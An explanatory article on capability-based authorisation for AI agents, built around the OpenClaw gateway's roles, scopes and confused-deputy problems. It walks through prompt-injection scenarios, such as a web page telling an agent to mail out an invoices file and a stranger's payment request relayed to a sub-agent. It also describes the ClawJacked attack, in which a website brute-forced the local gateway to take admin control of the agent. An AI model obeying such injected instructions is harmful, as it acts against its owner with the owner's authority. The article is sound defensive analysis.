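# Capability-based authorisation for AI agents: who may control a device, and how callers are classified

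## Principals, privileges and capabilities: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. It might run a shell command, read the result, and then open a file or send a message. If those tools can act on a person's own computer, there must be rules for whose orders the agent may carry out there and what those orders may cover. Capability-based authorisation is one way to set these rules. The right to act comes from an unforgeable object sent with the request, rather than from the requester's identity. The idea dates from the 1960s, and most of its vocabulary comes from operating systems.

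Suppose an agent runs on a laptop and its owner sits at the keyboard. The owner's phone is also connected so that the agent can use the camera. A colleague writes to the agent in a work chat channel, and during a job the agent reads a web page written by a stranger. The laptop's disk holds a file, invoices.csv, which the owner is allowed to read and change but the colleague is not allowed to see.

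In OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent, the control service is called the gateway. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes it as a background process on the owner's machine, separate from the model, that handles routing, authentication and sessions. A node is a device that connects to the gateway and offers it commands, as the phone does with its camera. An operator gives orders to the gateway or manages it. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* assigns this role to client programs such as the command line, the browser control page and automation scripts. The owner at the keyboard acts through one of these programs.

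The colleague has neither role, only a chat account whose messages the gateway lets through. That may be enough to use the agent's tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority over them. The web page has no account or role, but its text reaches the same model.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

In computer security, a principal is a party on whose authority a request is made. Saltzer and Schroeder's standard 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined it as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. A principal need not correspond to one person. Someone who manages valuable data might log in under a second identity for everyday work, so that a mistake cannot affect the data. A committee might share an identity that no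 member can use alone.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, extend the term to five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools and services they use. The stranger's web page belongs to the last layer, which is awkward because the agent needs permission to use a service and then takes in whatever text the service returns.

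Authentication establishes who a principal is, and authorisation determines what that principal may do. When the chat service confirms that a message came from the colleague's account, it has authenticated the colleague but has not settled what the colleague may do with invoices.csv. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that a valid credential shows which agent is calling, but not whether anyone delegated this particular action to it. Identifiers can also be mistaken for proof of authorisation. OpenClaw attaches a session key to each conversation, and has to remind people who report bugs that the key only selects a conversation and is not evidence of the sender's rights.

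### Lists and tickets

Suppose the agent tries to read invoices.csv. Most operating systems decide whether to allow this with an access-control list, a list of principals kept with each file. The agent passes the file's name to the operating system, which opens the file if the list has an entry allowing the agent's account to read it. The owner started the agent, so it runs under the owner's account and the check succeeds. The check would also succeed if the colleague had prompted the request, because the operating system checks only the account. This kind of power is called ambient authority. A program has it because of who runs the program, and every action the program takes can use it without naming it.

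In a capability system, the agent starts with no right to any file. When the owner picks invoices.csv in a dialogue box, the agent receives a reference that permits reading that file. To read the file, the agent presents the reference. The system checks that the reference is genuine and permits reading, without consulting an access list. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a reference "an unforgeable ticket". If the agent handles the colleague's messages in a separate process that never received the reference, that process cannot read the file.

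*Early Capability Architectures* credits the word "capability" to Dennis and Van Horn of MIT, in 1966, though a few earlier machines had similar addressing. In their design, the supervisor, the core of the system that is now usually called the kernel, keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to an object and records what the computation may do with it, such as read, write or execute. The program handles only an entry's position in the list. It cannot forge a capability, because a number that matches no entry gives it no access and only the kernel can add entries.

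Two machines on a network don't share a kernel, so cryptography protects the capability instead. The issuer writes out the right, for instance "read invoices.csv until six o'clock", and signs it with a private key. The machine that holds the file checks the signature, which fails if anyone has altered the text. A signed token can also cover a single tool call. A long random secret works as a token too, since nobody can guess it. In its simplest form, either kind of token works for anyone who copies it, unlike an entry in a kernel's list. This is a concern with an agent that might repeat in one conversation what it read in another.

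Saltzer and Schroeder set out the drawbacks of capabilities early. An owner who regrets handing over a plain ticket cannot disable the copy, and the recipient can pass on further copies. Finding out who can now reach the file means searching the whole system for tickets, whereas with a list the owner can see who has access and strike off a name. They also described Redell's remedy, in which the owner hands out a reference to an intermediate object that leads to the file, and can later destroy that object to cut off access.

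Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, listed three myths about capabilities, including that they are irrevocable and that they are formally equivalent to access lists. Much of the disagreement over revocation depends on which system is meant. The objection that capabilities can't be revoked holds for bare tickets that anyone can copy, but is much weaker when access goes through an intermediary, although someone has to set up the intermediary before revocation is needed. Even in 1975, most real systems combined lists and capabilities, with lists for people to manage and capabilities underneath for speed.

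### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) described the accident in *The Confused Deputy*, an account he called "nearly true" because he had changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating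 system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing records were lost.

It is hard to say which part was at fault. Hardy found a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The rule for when a program could open a file had also grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

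He concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its license, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. A program like this, tricked into using its own authority for a party that lacks it, is therefore called a confused deputy. The team first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and request a file on the user's authority alone, so that a request for BILL would fail. But some programs turned out to need more than two hats, and other things besides files needed protection.

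With capabilities, the compiler would hold a ticket for STAT, and the user would hand over a ticket for the output file instead of a name. A user with no right to BILL would have no ticket for it to hand over. The trick relied on combining the user's choice of file with the compiler's permission, but a ticket carries both the choice and the permission, so the two cannot be separated. A 2016 blog summary, also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, reports the general claim that confused deputies are inherent in systems that run on ambient authority.

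### The agent as deputy

The laptop's owner might ask the agent to summarise the stranger's web page, which contains an instruction for any agent reading it to mail invoices.csv to a certain address. If the model complies, the operating system allows it to open the file because the owner's account is opening the owner's file. The agent is in the same position as the compiler, with the owner's full rights in place of the compiler's license and the page's text in place of the file name.

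Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow instructions from someone with no authority over it. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it for interview. Some instructions an agent picks up during a task are useful, though. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another and summarises both, as a sensible assistant would. They distinguish the useful case from the harmful one by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

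Every write in the code of Hardy's compiler had a definite purpose, and the code lacked only a way to declare it. A language model, however, receives the owner's request and the page as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the technology has no inherent division between instructions and data. The centre therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". According to The Record's account of this advice, the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models.

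That seems right for hat-switching, which needs a deputy that can tell whom it is acting for, but it is too pessimistic for capabilities. Their protection depends on what the deputy holds, so an agent that holds only a reference to one web page cannot mail the invoices, however confused it gets. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, reason this way about an email agent. The agent does not need tools that send, forward or delete mail to summarise a message, and if it has them while reading a hostile message, the only defence is the model's willingness to refuse. They concede that limiting tools in this way does nothing against misuse of a tool the task requires. For example, an owner who wants the page summarised and the summary mailed to a client has to let the agent send mail.

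### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975 apply directly here. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage an error can do and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, which requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. The laptop's operating system checks the agent's every attempt to open a file, but when the source of the request is a web page, it wrongly identifies the owner as the source.

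Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's needs become known only when the owner types a request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a browser agent told to comment on GitLab issue 745 needs access to that issue and its comment box, and should have no access to the rest of the account. If the owner next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions ought to change again, but by then the model's working text contains whatever strangers have written on the issue page. Wiping that text is safe, but the agent loses everything it had learned about the job.

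Mediation is difficult with such agents because many of them act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks does little to control what a click will do. Surapani and colleagues propose putting the check at the tool call, when a plan turns into an external effect.

### Two ambiguous words, and the trouble with scopes

In AI research, "capability" usually means what a model can do, while in security it means a right to act on a particular thing. Iyer and Babu use both senses in one paper, for a model's skill at choosing the correct tool and for the authority that a tool confers. OpenClaw uses a third sense when it calls nodes "capability hosts", meaning devices that offer commands.

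"Operator" also has more than one meaning. In OpenClaw it is a person or client program that gives orders to the gateway. For Surapani and colleagues it is the organisation that configures the agent, chooses its tools and supplies its credentials. They also call this organisation the deployer, which is a clearer term. The owner of the laptop fits both definitions, but an employee who uses a company's agent usually fits neither.

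People also call systems of named scopes "capability-based", but a scope is different from a capability. A scope is a named bundle of permitted operations, such as read, write or admin in OpenClaw. When a request arrives, the gateway looks up which scope the operation needs and checks whether it is on the caller's recorded list. This list check can work well, and a token that carries scopes may be impossible to forge, but a scope defines only the kind of operation the caller may perform. The caller names the target separately, in ordinary text. A client with permission to write can therefore ask for a write to anything the gateway can reach. If that client is a program acting on text it has just read, a stranger may have chosen the target, as the user at Tymshare chose BILL.

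## How roles and scopes mark out administrators

OpenClaw's gateway works out each connection's permissions from the client's role, the credential it presents, the scopes on record and any limits the deployer has added, rather than from a single list of administrators. Suppose the laptop's owner lets the colleague use the gateway directly, through the browser control page as well as the chat channel. The page sits behind the company's login server, which checks each visitor's identity and passes the verified name to the gateway. OpenClaw calls such a server a trusted proxy.

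### From connection to scopes

In OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol handshake*, the gateway first sends a challenge containing a one-time number and a timestamp. The colleague's browser replies with the role and scopes it wants, a credential if it has one, and the device's public key. It also signs the challenge with the matching private key. In the format that OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* recommends, the signature also covers the requested role and scopes, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse the reply later or change it to request more access. The gateway then answers with the role and scopes it will enforce, which may be fewer than the browser requested.

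The owner's phone connects as a node with an empty list of scopes, and declares the commands it offers, such as taking a photo. The gateway treats this declaration as a claim and checks it against its own list of permitted commands. There is also a worker role for cloud machines that run jobs, which can use only five methods. (A method is a named request that a client can send to the gateway.)

Connecting as an operator does not make a client an administrator. That depends on its scopes, and the scopes it can get depend partly on its credential:

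- A shared secret is one password or token for the whole gateway, and proves only that the caller knows it.
- A device token comes from the gateway after someone has approved the device, and carries the role and scopes they approved.
- A verified name, from a trusted proxy or from the private-network service Tailscale, identifies a person.

The gateway normally discards any scopes requested by an operator client that presents no device key, with a narrow exception for internal programs on the gateway's own machine.

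OpenClaw lists ten scopes. Their full names begin with "operator.", which the table leaves out.

| Scope | What it permits | Other scopes it includes |
|---|---|---|
| admin | Changing configuration, installing updates, high-risk approvals | All |
| write | Sending messages, invoking tools, relaying commands to nodes | read, talk, sessions.read, sessions.write |
| read | Viewing status, logs, conversations and audit records | sessions.read |
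| sessions.write | Starting and continuing one's own conversations | sessions.read |
| sessions.read | Reading the conversations visible to the caller | None |
| pairing | Approving, removing and revoking devices | None |
| approvals | Deciding on commands and plugin actions that await approval | None |
| questions | Reading and answering the agent's questions | None |
| talk | Running voice sessions | None |
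| talk.secrets | Reading voice settings, including their secret keys | None |

Only the admin scope includes all the others, and it will also cover any scope the developers add later. The other scopes do not follow a single order, because a client with write can send the agent a message but cannot approve a new phone, while a client with only pairing can approve some devices but cannot read a conversation. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* lists eight scopes because it leaves out the two for sessions.

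Most of this comes from OpenClaw's own documentation, but *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, describes the same operator and node roles, named scopes and scope requirement for each method.

### Combining grants and limits

The colleague's scopes can come from two places. One is the record of the colleague's browser as an approved device. The other is an identity grant, an entry in the gateway's configuration that gives scopes to a verified name. Two limits can then reduce them. The trusted proxy can attach a session cap to the connection, and the deployer can give the colleague a named role with a ceiling. The gateway combines all four as follows:

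effective = ((device scopes ∪ identity grant) ∩ session cap) ∩ role ceiling

The symbol ∪ means everything in either set, and ∩ means only what is in both. The gateway has to expand each scope into the scopes it includes before it intersects the sets.

Suppose the owner approved the colleague's browser for the read scope, but an identity grant gives the colleague the admin scope. The proxy caps the session at write, and the colleague's role allows at most read and approvals.

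1. The device scopes and the identity grant together contain read and admin. As admin includes everything, this expands to all ten scopes.
2. The cap of write expands to write, read, talk, sessions.read and sessions.write. Those five remain.
3. The ceiling expands to read, sessions.read and approvals. Only read and sessions.read are in both sets, so these are the colleague's effective scopes.

The colleague can read the logs but cannot send a message, despite the admin grant. The colleague also lacks the approvals scope, which the role allows but the session cap had already removed. If the gateway compared the scope names without expanding them, neither read nor admin would match a cap of write, and the colleague would have no scopes.

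The gateway can apply the two limits in either order with the same result, but it has to take the union before both. If it added the identity grant last, the colleague would get admin back. Both limits are optional. If the proxy sends no cap, the gateway applies none, but a blank cap removes every scope. If the deployer configures no roles, there is no ceiling, and the colleague in the example would be a full administrator.

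An identity grant lasts only for the session and does not change the device's record. It requires a verified name, so someone who connects with the shared password never receives the grant.

### Named roles and the check on each method

A named role covers more than scopes. In OpenClaw's sample configuration, a maintainer has read, write and approvals and can take part in other people's conversations. A guest has only the two session scopes, can view but not join other people's conversations, and must work in a sandbox. An administrator can assign a role to a person directly. Otherwise the gateway uses the role linked to the person's GitHub login, or the default role if there is none.

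Once roles are in place, OpenClaw's gateway stops issuing reusable device tokens to people who log in with a verified name. Each token belongs to a device rather than a person, so anyone holding one could escape the ceiling, the same weakness copyable tickets have.

The gateway then checks the method of every request. It refuses any method that has no assigned scope, so a method that a developer forgets to classify stays blocked. Some methods need different scopes depending on what the caller asks them to do. A request to the agent ordinarily needs write, but it needs admin if it contains a command to reset the conversation. Sending a chat message also needs write, and a message that begins with "/config set" needs admin as well, because it changes the gateway's configuration.

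Recognising a typed command is fairly easy, but it is harder to control what happens when a caller asks the agent in ordinary language to do the same thing with a tool. OSV's *GHSA-jr6x-2q95-fh2g* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes such a failure. Callers with write scope could start an agent run in which the agent could use owner-only tools, including those that control the gateway and schedule jobs. The gateway checked whether the caller could start the run but did not apply the same limit to the agent's tools. The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.1. The entry rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10, but that score assumes an attacker with no privileges, while the description requires an authenticated caller with write scope.

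### Administrators in fact, if not in name

A list of scopes shows what the gateway will accept over one connection, but a person may have power over the same machine by another route. It is therefore safer to treat a principal as admin-like if it can change policy, grant authority to others or run arbitrary code on the host, whatever its label. Any of these powers tends to lead to the others. For example, someone who can run code under the owner's account can rewrite the policy file, and someone who can rewrite that file can usually arrange to run code.

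A person may be able to edit the gateway's configuration files without ever having connected to it. They have no role or scopes, but they could add an identity grant that gives their own name admin. If live reloading is on, the gateway will apply the change without a restart. OpenClaw therefore tells deployers to treat anyone who can modify these files as a trusted operator. The agent can often edit them too, because without a sandbox it normally runs under the owner's account. It then meets this definition of a trusted operator, and a stranger whose text can steer the agent nearly meets it.

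Someone who can approve a device that runs shell commands is also admin-like, because the approval makes another machine available for running code. Approving a node that offers a shell does require the admin scope. A node with ordinary commands requires the pairing and write scopes, and a node that offers no commands requires only the pairing scope.

A caller using the gateway's web (HTTP) endpoints can declare that a request should have only certain scopes. But if the caller presents the shared password, the gateway ignores any such narrowing, according to OpenClaw's *Tools invoke API*. It restores the full default set of scopes, including admin, and treats the request as the owner's. If an owner gave the password to a monitoring script that declared only the read scope, the script would still be an administrator, as would anyone who stole the password from it.

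By default, the endpoint for calling single tools blocks shell commands, file changes and the gateway's control tool. This makes a leaked password less immediately useful there, but a deployer can lift the block, and the endpoints that start agent runs also restore the full scopes. A role ceiling doesn't help either, because roles apply to verified people and the password doesn't identify anyone. If the script logs in through a trusted proxy instead, the gateway applies the narrower scopes the script declares.

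The shared password has not always granted the same access on every route. OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) describes a flaw that let a client with the password attach an unapproved device key and claim any operator scope, including admin. OSV classified this as privilege escalation, even though the project's security policy that same month treated access to the HTTP endpoints as full operator access. Someone with the password can use the most permissive route, so that route's access is what matters when deciding whom to trust with it.

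The write scope is harder to classify. In OpenClaw's default setup for a single trusted operator, the agent can run shell commands on the host without approval. A client with write can therefore message the agent and ask it to run a command that edits the configuration file. The gateway's admin check on configuration methods would not apply, because the edit would bypass them. On such a machine, write is admin-like unless the deployer has sandboxed the agent or removed its shell tool. The model might refuse the request, but its refusal is not a permission check. The colleague with only read has much less control, as does a guest whose role requires a sandbox.

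### Authority held for someone else

The scopes describe what a connection may do. With agents, it also matters whom the connection is acting for. Surapani and colleagues try to keep track of this by distinguishing five layers of principals, numbered 0 to 4.

| Layer | Principal | Part in the laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | The owner or colleague who asks for a task |
| 1 | Deployer | The owner, who configures the gateway and supplies credentials |
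| 2 | Orchestrating agent | The main agent, which plans the task and chooses tools |
| 3 | Sub-agent | A helper that the main agent starts for part of the task |
| 4 | Tool endpoint | The file system, a mail service, the phone's camera or a web page |

Legitimate authority starts with the human and is constrained by the deployer's policy. It should narrow, or at least not widen, each time one layer passes work to the next. The layer numbers show the order of authority, not how the network is arranged, so one person can occupy two layers, and a task may involve several sub-agents or none. OpenClaw divides its roles differently. Its operator role covers the owner's browser, the colleague's browser and an automation script, while the main agent has no connection role of its own.

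Suppose the owner asks the agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The agent reads a stranger's message asking for a payment and passes the request to a finance sub-agent, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The sub-agent then calls a payment service with a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues use a case much like this one to show how an action that nobody authorised can pass every check. The service can verify that the caller has permission to make payments, but it has no way to detect that the owner asked for a summary or that the payment request came from a stranger.

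In a flat list of scopes, an entry such as "send email" does not specify the recipient, the documents the message may draw on, who asked for it or how the request reached the sender. It also does not expire when the task is finished. An action may be reasonable as the first step of a job but unreasonable as the fiftieth, after the owner has changed the instructions, and the scope is the same in both cases. Scopes can also be a problem in combination, because an agent with permission to read a calendar, a location history and an inbox may work out something about a person that none of them reveals alone.

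Adding more scopes would help only partly, because a deployer could split "send email" into internal and external mail but could not create a scope in advance for every task an owner might type.

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a record of who gave authority to whom and another of where the agent's information came from, and consulting both when the agent calls a tool. Tool endpoints, such as OpenClaw's nodes, appear in both records. A node has no operator scopes, but after pairing it can publish skills, which are written instructions that the gateway includes in what the agent reads. A node therefore has more influence than its empty scope list suggests, though a deployer can turn this feature off.

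OpenClaw records whose authority a sub-agent is using, but it does this outside its scopes. When a conversation starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent stays tied to the authority of the person who began the work and to any sandbox that person's role requires. The gateway takes this connection from its own records, so a caller can't claim it by copying an identifier. However, the scopes still don't describe the task for which the person delegated that authority.

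Surapani and colleagues base their argument about design on a review of 89 sources, and they do not measure how often agents misuse borrowed authority. Anyone can still check that the flat list of scopes has no field for a task or a recipient, but how much damage this causes in practice is less certain.

### One gateway, one circle of trust

OpenClaw's developers support one gateway for a single operator or for a team whose members trust each other. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. The developers describe scopes and named roles as guardrails within the trusted group, and do not claim that scopes protect users from one another. For instance, any client with the read scope can see certain audit records for the whole gateway, even if its role hides other people's conversations.

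This position is reasonable because a scope check controls who may give the agent an order, but without a sandbox the agent then acts with all the ambient authority of its operating-system account. Separate accounts or machines add a barrier beneath the gateway, so a mistake in one of its many method checks is less likely to matter. Deployers are also better off knowing this limit than relying on a protection the software was never designed to give.

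Research mostly supports the warning. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway's connection interface accounted for 121 of them, including seven rated critical, which was more than any other part. They found that each layer, and often each place in the code, made its own trust decisions, with no single policy boundary. Such a design is a poor basis for separating hostile users. The counts partly reflect how hard people looked, since the first wave of advisories came from a coordinated audit, and they do not measure how often attackers exploited the flaws.

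The same study also gives evidence against relying too heavily on a trusted circle, which is only as reliable as the check on who belongs to it. In 13 of the advisories, the code that connects OpenClaw to chat services recognised approved senders by names that users could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could pass the check by taking an approved person's display name, and so join the circle without anyone's consent.

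OpenClaw's own features also make this position harder to maintain. It now offers guest roles, default roles for newcomers and a plugin for visitors, and its documentation lists settings to change "before admitting people you do not trust with the Gateway host". These guests get separate sandboxes, and their sessions fail if no sandbox is available, but the sandbox does not cover everything. One method of running code executes it inside the gateway process by default, and a guest allowed to view other people's conversations can read complete shared transcripts, including tool output. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because a deployer can distrust someone with the host without expecting an attack from them. But a deployer would find it hard to judge how much hostility the guest role can withstand.

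A more basic objection is that trust between people does not extend to what they ask the agent to read. Even if the owner and the colleague trust each other completely, either may ask it to summarise a hostile web page. Separate gateways would limit the damage to one person's files but would not prevent it. OpenClaw advises deployers to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit what it can reach. It also closes reports of prompt injection that involve no bypass of policy, authentication or a sandbox, because they fall outside its definition of a vulnerability. That is a defensible way to sort bug reports, but it leaves deployers to deal with the most likely way for a stranger's orders to reach the agent.

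Although the maintainers call scopes guardrails, they have generally not used the label as an excuse to neglect them. A March 2026 entry in GitLab's advisory database describes a command for editing the list of approved senders that lacked an admin check. According to the entry, the report was in scope because the failure lay within OpenClaw's own distinction between write and admin and did not depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway. In OSV's *GHSA-767m-xrhc-fxm7* (2026), the maintainers also confirmed that a client with the write scope could reach admin-level Telegram settings and create lasting scheduled jobs. They rated the flaw medium rather than high because the caller had to be authenticated and the flaw reached only particular functions.

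OpenClaw has an experimental tool for people who cannot trust each other. It gives each customer or organisation a separate gateway in its own container, with its own credentials and network. The laptop's owner could similarly set up a separate gateway for the colleague on another machine. The colleague's agent would then have no access to the owner's account, but the two people would no longer share an agent and conversations, which was the reason for letting the colleague in.

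## Local or remote: location as evidence of trust

The laptop's owner works at its keyboard, while the colleague connects from somewhere else. Many permission systems trust local requests more than remote ones, which seems natural. A computer cannot directly observe whether the person making a request is at its keyboard, so these systems can only check something related, such as the address a connection came from.

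### Three meanings of "local"

The simplest check is where the connection comes from. A program on the laptop can reach the gateway through the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, and traffic to that address never leaves the machine. By default, OpenClaw's gateway listens only on that address.

The operating system can also report which account a process runs under. This is better evidence of whose program is making the request, but it covers every program the owner starts, including the browser and the agent. Physical presence is harder to establish. The operating system can identify which login session controls the screen and keyboard, but not who is sitting there.

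| What the check establishes | Whom it stops | Whom it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The connection came from this machine | Anyone connecting directly from another machine | Other accounts on the machine, web pages open in its browser, outside traffic that a local program forwards |
| The process runs under the owner's account | Other accounts on the machine | Malware the owner has started, anyone logged in remotely as the owner |
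| The session controls the screen and keyboard | Remote logins, background sessions | A visitor at an unlocked machine, any software running in that session |

An attacker may pass one check and fail another. Suppose someone steals the owner's password and logs in from abroad over SSH, a protocol for running commands on a distant machine. The thief fails the check for physical presence, but the thief's programs run under the owner's account, and any connection they make to the gateway comes from 127.0.0.1. If the owner started the agent from the desktop, the agent passes all three checks, even when it is acting on a message from the colleague.

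### Rules in Windows and Linux

Microsoft's *Description of User Account Control and remote restrictions in Windows Vista* explains how Windows restricts some administrators who connect over a network. The rule applies to accounts that exist only on one computer and belong to its Administrators group. When someone uses such an account to open a shared folder from another machine, Windows removes the administrator rights from the access token, its record of what that session may do. The user can't regain them by approving a prompt, as they could at the keyboard, and has to log on interactively to administer the computer.

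The rule depends on how someone logs on, not where they are. Remote Desktop counts as an interactive logon, so a technician in another country can use it to work as an administrator. But a program running on the computer loses administrator rights if it connects back to the same computer over the network. Microsoft says the rule is partly meant to prevent such "loopback attacks", which malware could use to get around the approval prompt.

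The restriction does not cover domain accounts, which an organisation manages in a central directory. A domain user who belongs to the Administrators group receives full rights over the network, as would anyone who stole that user's password. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Windows 11 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), a set of American defence requirements, still requires the restriction on computers in a domain, for the narrower purpose of stopping an attacker from using a local administrator account to move from one computer to the next. A deployer can turn the restriction off with one registry setting, but Tenable's *Ensure 'Apply UAC restrictions to local accounts on network logons'* lists the restriction as the Windows default.

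On Linux, a service called polkit decides whether an ordinary program may have a privileged one do something for it, such as format a disk. The developer of the privileged program gives each action three default settings:

- "allow_active" is for a local session that currently controls the screen and keyboard.
- "allow_inactive" is for a local session in the background.
- "allow_any" is, in practice, for everyone else, including people connected over SSH.

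*&lt;defaults&gt; in policy declarations*, an exchange on polkit's mailing list, gives an example of a session that is local but inactive, in which the user is on a different virtual terminal from the one displayed. The setting for each kind of session can allow an action, refuse it, or require the password of the session's owner or an administrator. A developer could therefore let the person at the screen mount a USB stick without a password, require an administrator's password from a user whose local session is inactive, and refuse someone on SSH.

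The name "allow_any" has misled developers. The manual describes it as applying to any client, but Williams, in *policy*, a note attached to a code change, explained that polkit evaluates the three settings separately and uses this one only for users who are not local. Walter (2014), in *PSA*, a message to Fedora Linux developers, complained that many services set it to "no", which shut out administrators working over SSH or through Cockpit, a browser-based administration tool. He advised treating remote users much the same as active local ones unless the service changed hardware at the seat. This distinction is useful because a remote user who ejects a disk may interfere with the person sitting there, while presence has little bearing on who should install updates.

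Polkit's defaults offer less protection against an agent running in the owner's desktop session, because the agent's requests come from an active local session no matter who prompted them. Requiring a password helps if the agent doesn't know it. But some settings keep an approval for a brief period, such as five minutes. According to the manual, the approval then covers the same action by the same program even if the details differ, so an owner who approved formatting one disk might also have allowed the agent to format another.

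### A web page that counted as local

OpenClaw's gateway used to relax its checks for connections from the same machine. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) showed in February that a website could exploit this to take over a visitor's agent. The flaw became known as ClawJacked.

Suppose the owner has protected the gateway with a password and opens a hostile web page. A script on the page opens a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to 127.0.0.1. Browsers normally prevent a page from reading another site's replies unless that site permits it, but they do not apply this rule to WebSockets. The browser only sends the page's address in the Origin header, and the server has to check that header and reject connections from pages it does not want.

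*Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) describes three faults that together made the attack work. The gateway checked the Origin header only when a client identified itself as the control page or the chat widget, so the script could avoid this check by claiming to be the command-line program. The gateway also classified the connection as local because it came from the laptop's own network address, and therefore approved the script as a new device without asking the owner. Finally, it exempted local connections from its limit on wrong passwords and did not record the failures.

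For other connections, the gateway allowed ten attempts a minute and locked callers out for five minutes if they exceeded that. In Luz's laboratory test, a browser script sustained more than 300 guesses a second. At that rate, a list of 10,000 passwords takes about 30 seconds and a list of 100,000 about five minutes. At ten guesses a minute, the shorter list would take almost 17 hours, and the owner would have to leave the page open throughout.

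A correct guess gave the script a session with administrator rights. It could give the agent orders, read conversations, change the gateway's configuration, schedule jobs and alter the rules for approving commands on connected nodes. Luz found that the gateway concealed secret values when it returned its configuration, but an attacker could still ask the agent to search private messages for passwords and keys. Particle News' *OpenClaw fixes ClawJacked flaw that let websites hijack local AI agents* oversimplifies this by saying that attackers could dump credentials. Oasis Security compared the result to a full compromise of the workstation for a developer with typical connections to other services. That seems fair if the agent can run shell commands without approval. The researchers demonstrated the whole sequence, from an unrelated website to a conversation with the agent, without any visible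 sign to the user, but their evidence doesn't include attacks on real users.

The attack also required the gateway to use password authentication with a guessable password, which is why OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". A long random token would have defeated the guessing, although the gateway would still have misclassified the connection.

The severity ratings differ partly because the raters disagreed about whether the attacker was local. OSV lists a score of 5.7 out of 10, which treats it as a local attack by someone who already has some privileges. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* lists a score of 7.5 on the same scale, attributed to the security company VulnCheck, which treats it as a network attack by someone with no privileges. The script runs on the victim's machine but its author may be anywhere, so each classification describes part of the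 attack.

OpenClaw's developers released a fix within a day of the report. The gateway now checks the origin of direct browser connections, however the client identifies itself. It also limits failed password attempts from browsers, even on loopback, and no longer silently approves new devices from web pages outside its own control page. OSV, NVD and Oasis Security all give 2026.2.25 as the first fixed version. Particle News gives 2026.2.26, a later release listed in NewReleases' *openclaw 2026.2.26*. It came out so soon after 2026.2.25 that someone may have mistaken the newest version for the first fixed one.

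Some later accounts also confuse ClawJacked with another flaw. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent systems, attaches the name to CVE-2026-25253, but ClawJacked's public record is CVE-2026-32025. That record links to the advisory GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4, which credits the report to an account named "luz-oasis". GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that, in the other flaw, a crafted link could make OpenClaw's control page connect to an attacker's server and send it the stored gateway token. That attack requires no password guessing. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) lists version 2026.1.29 as the fix. An owner who stopped updating at that version would have been protected from the token theft but still exposed to ClawJacked.

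### Browsers and proxies

Both flaws worked against gateways that listened only on loopback, because the victim's own browser made the connection. OpenClaw's browser-control features had previously had the same problem. NVD's *CVE-2026-28458* describes a relay, fixed in version 2026.2.1, that let websites connect over loopback without a token. Until version 2026.2.14, according to NVD, a related service let hostile pages open tabs or change cookies. OpenClaw's developers had therefore added an origin check to one local service less than two weeks before Oasis Security reported the gap in the gateway.

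Browsers were starting to close the gap, but unevenly. Luz reported that in early 2026 Chrome and Edge asked for permission before a public page could make ordinary requests to local addresses, but did not yet ask about WebSockets. Firefox covered WebSockets, but by default only for people using its strict privacy setting. Safari blocked secure pages from opening the connection because it was unencrypted. A gateway can't rely on these protections because its owner may use any browser.

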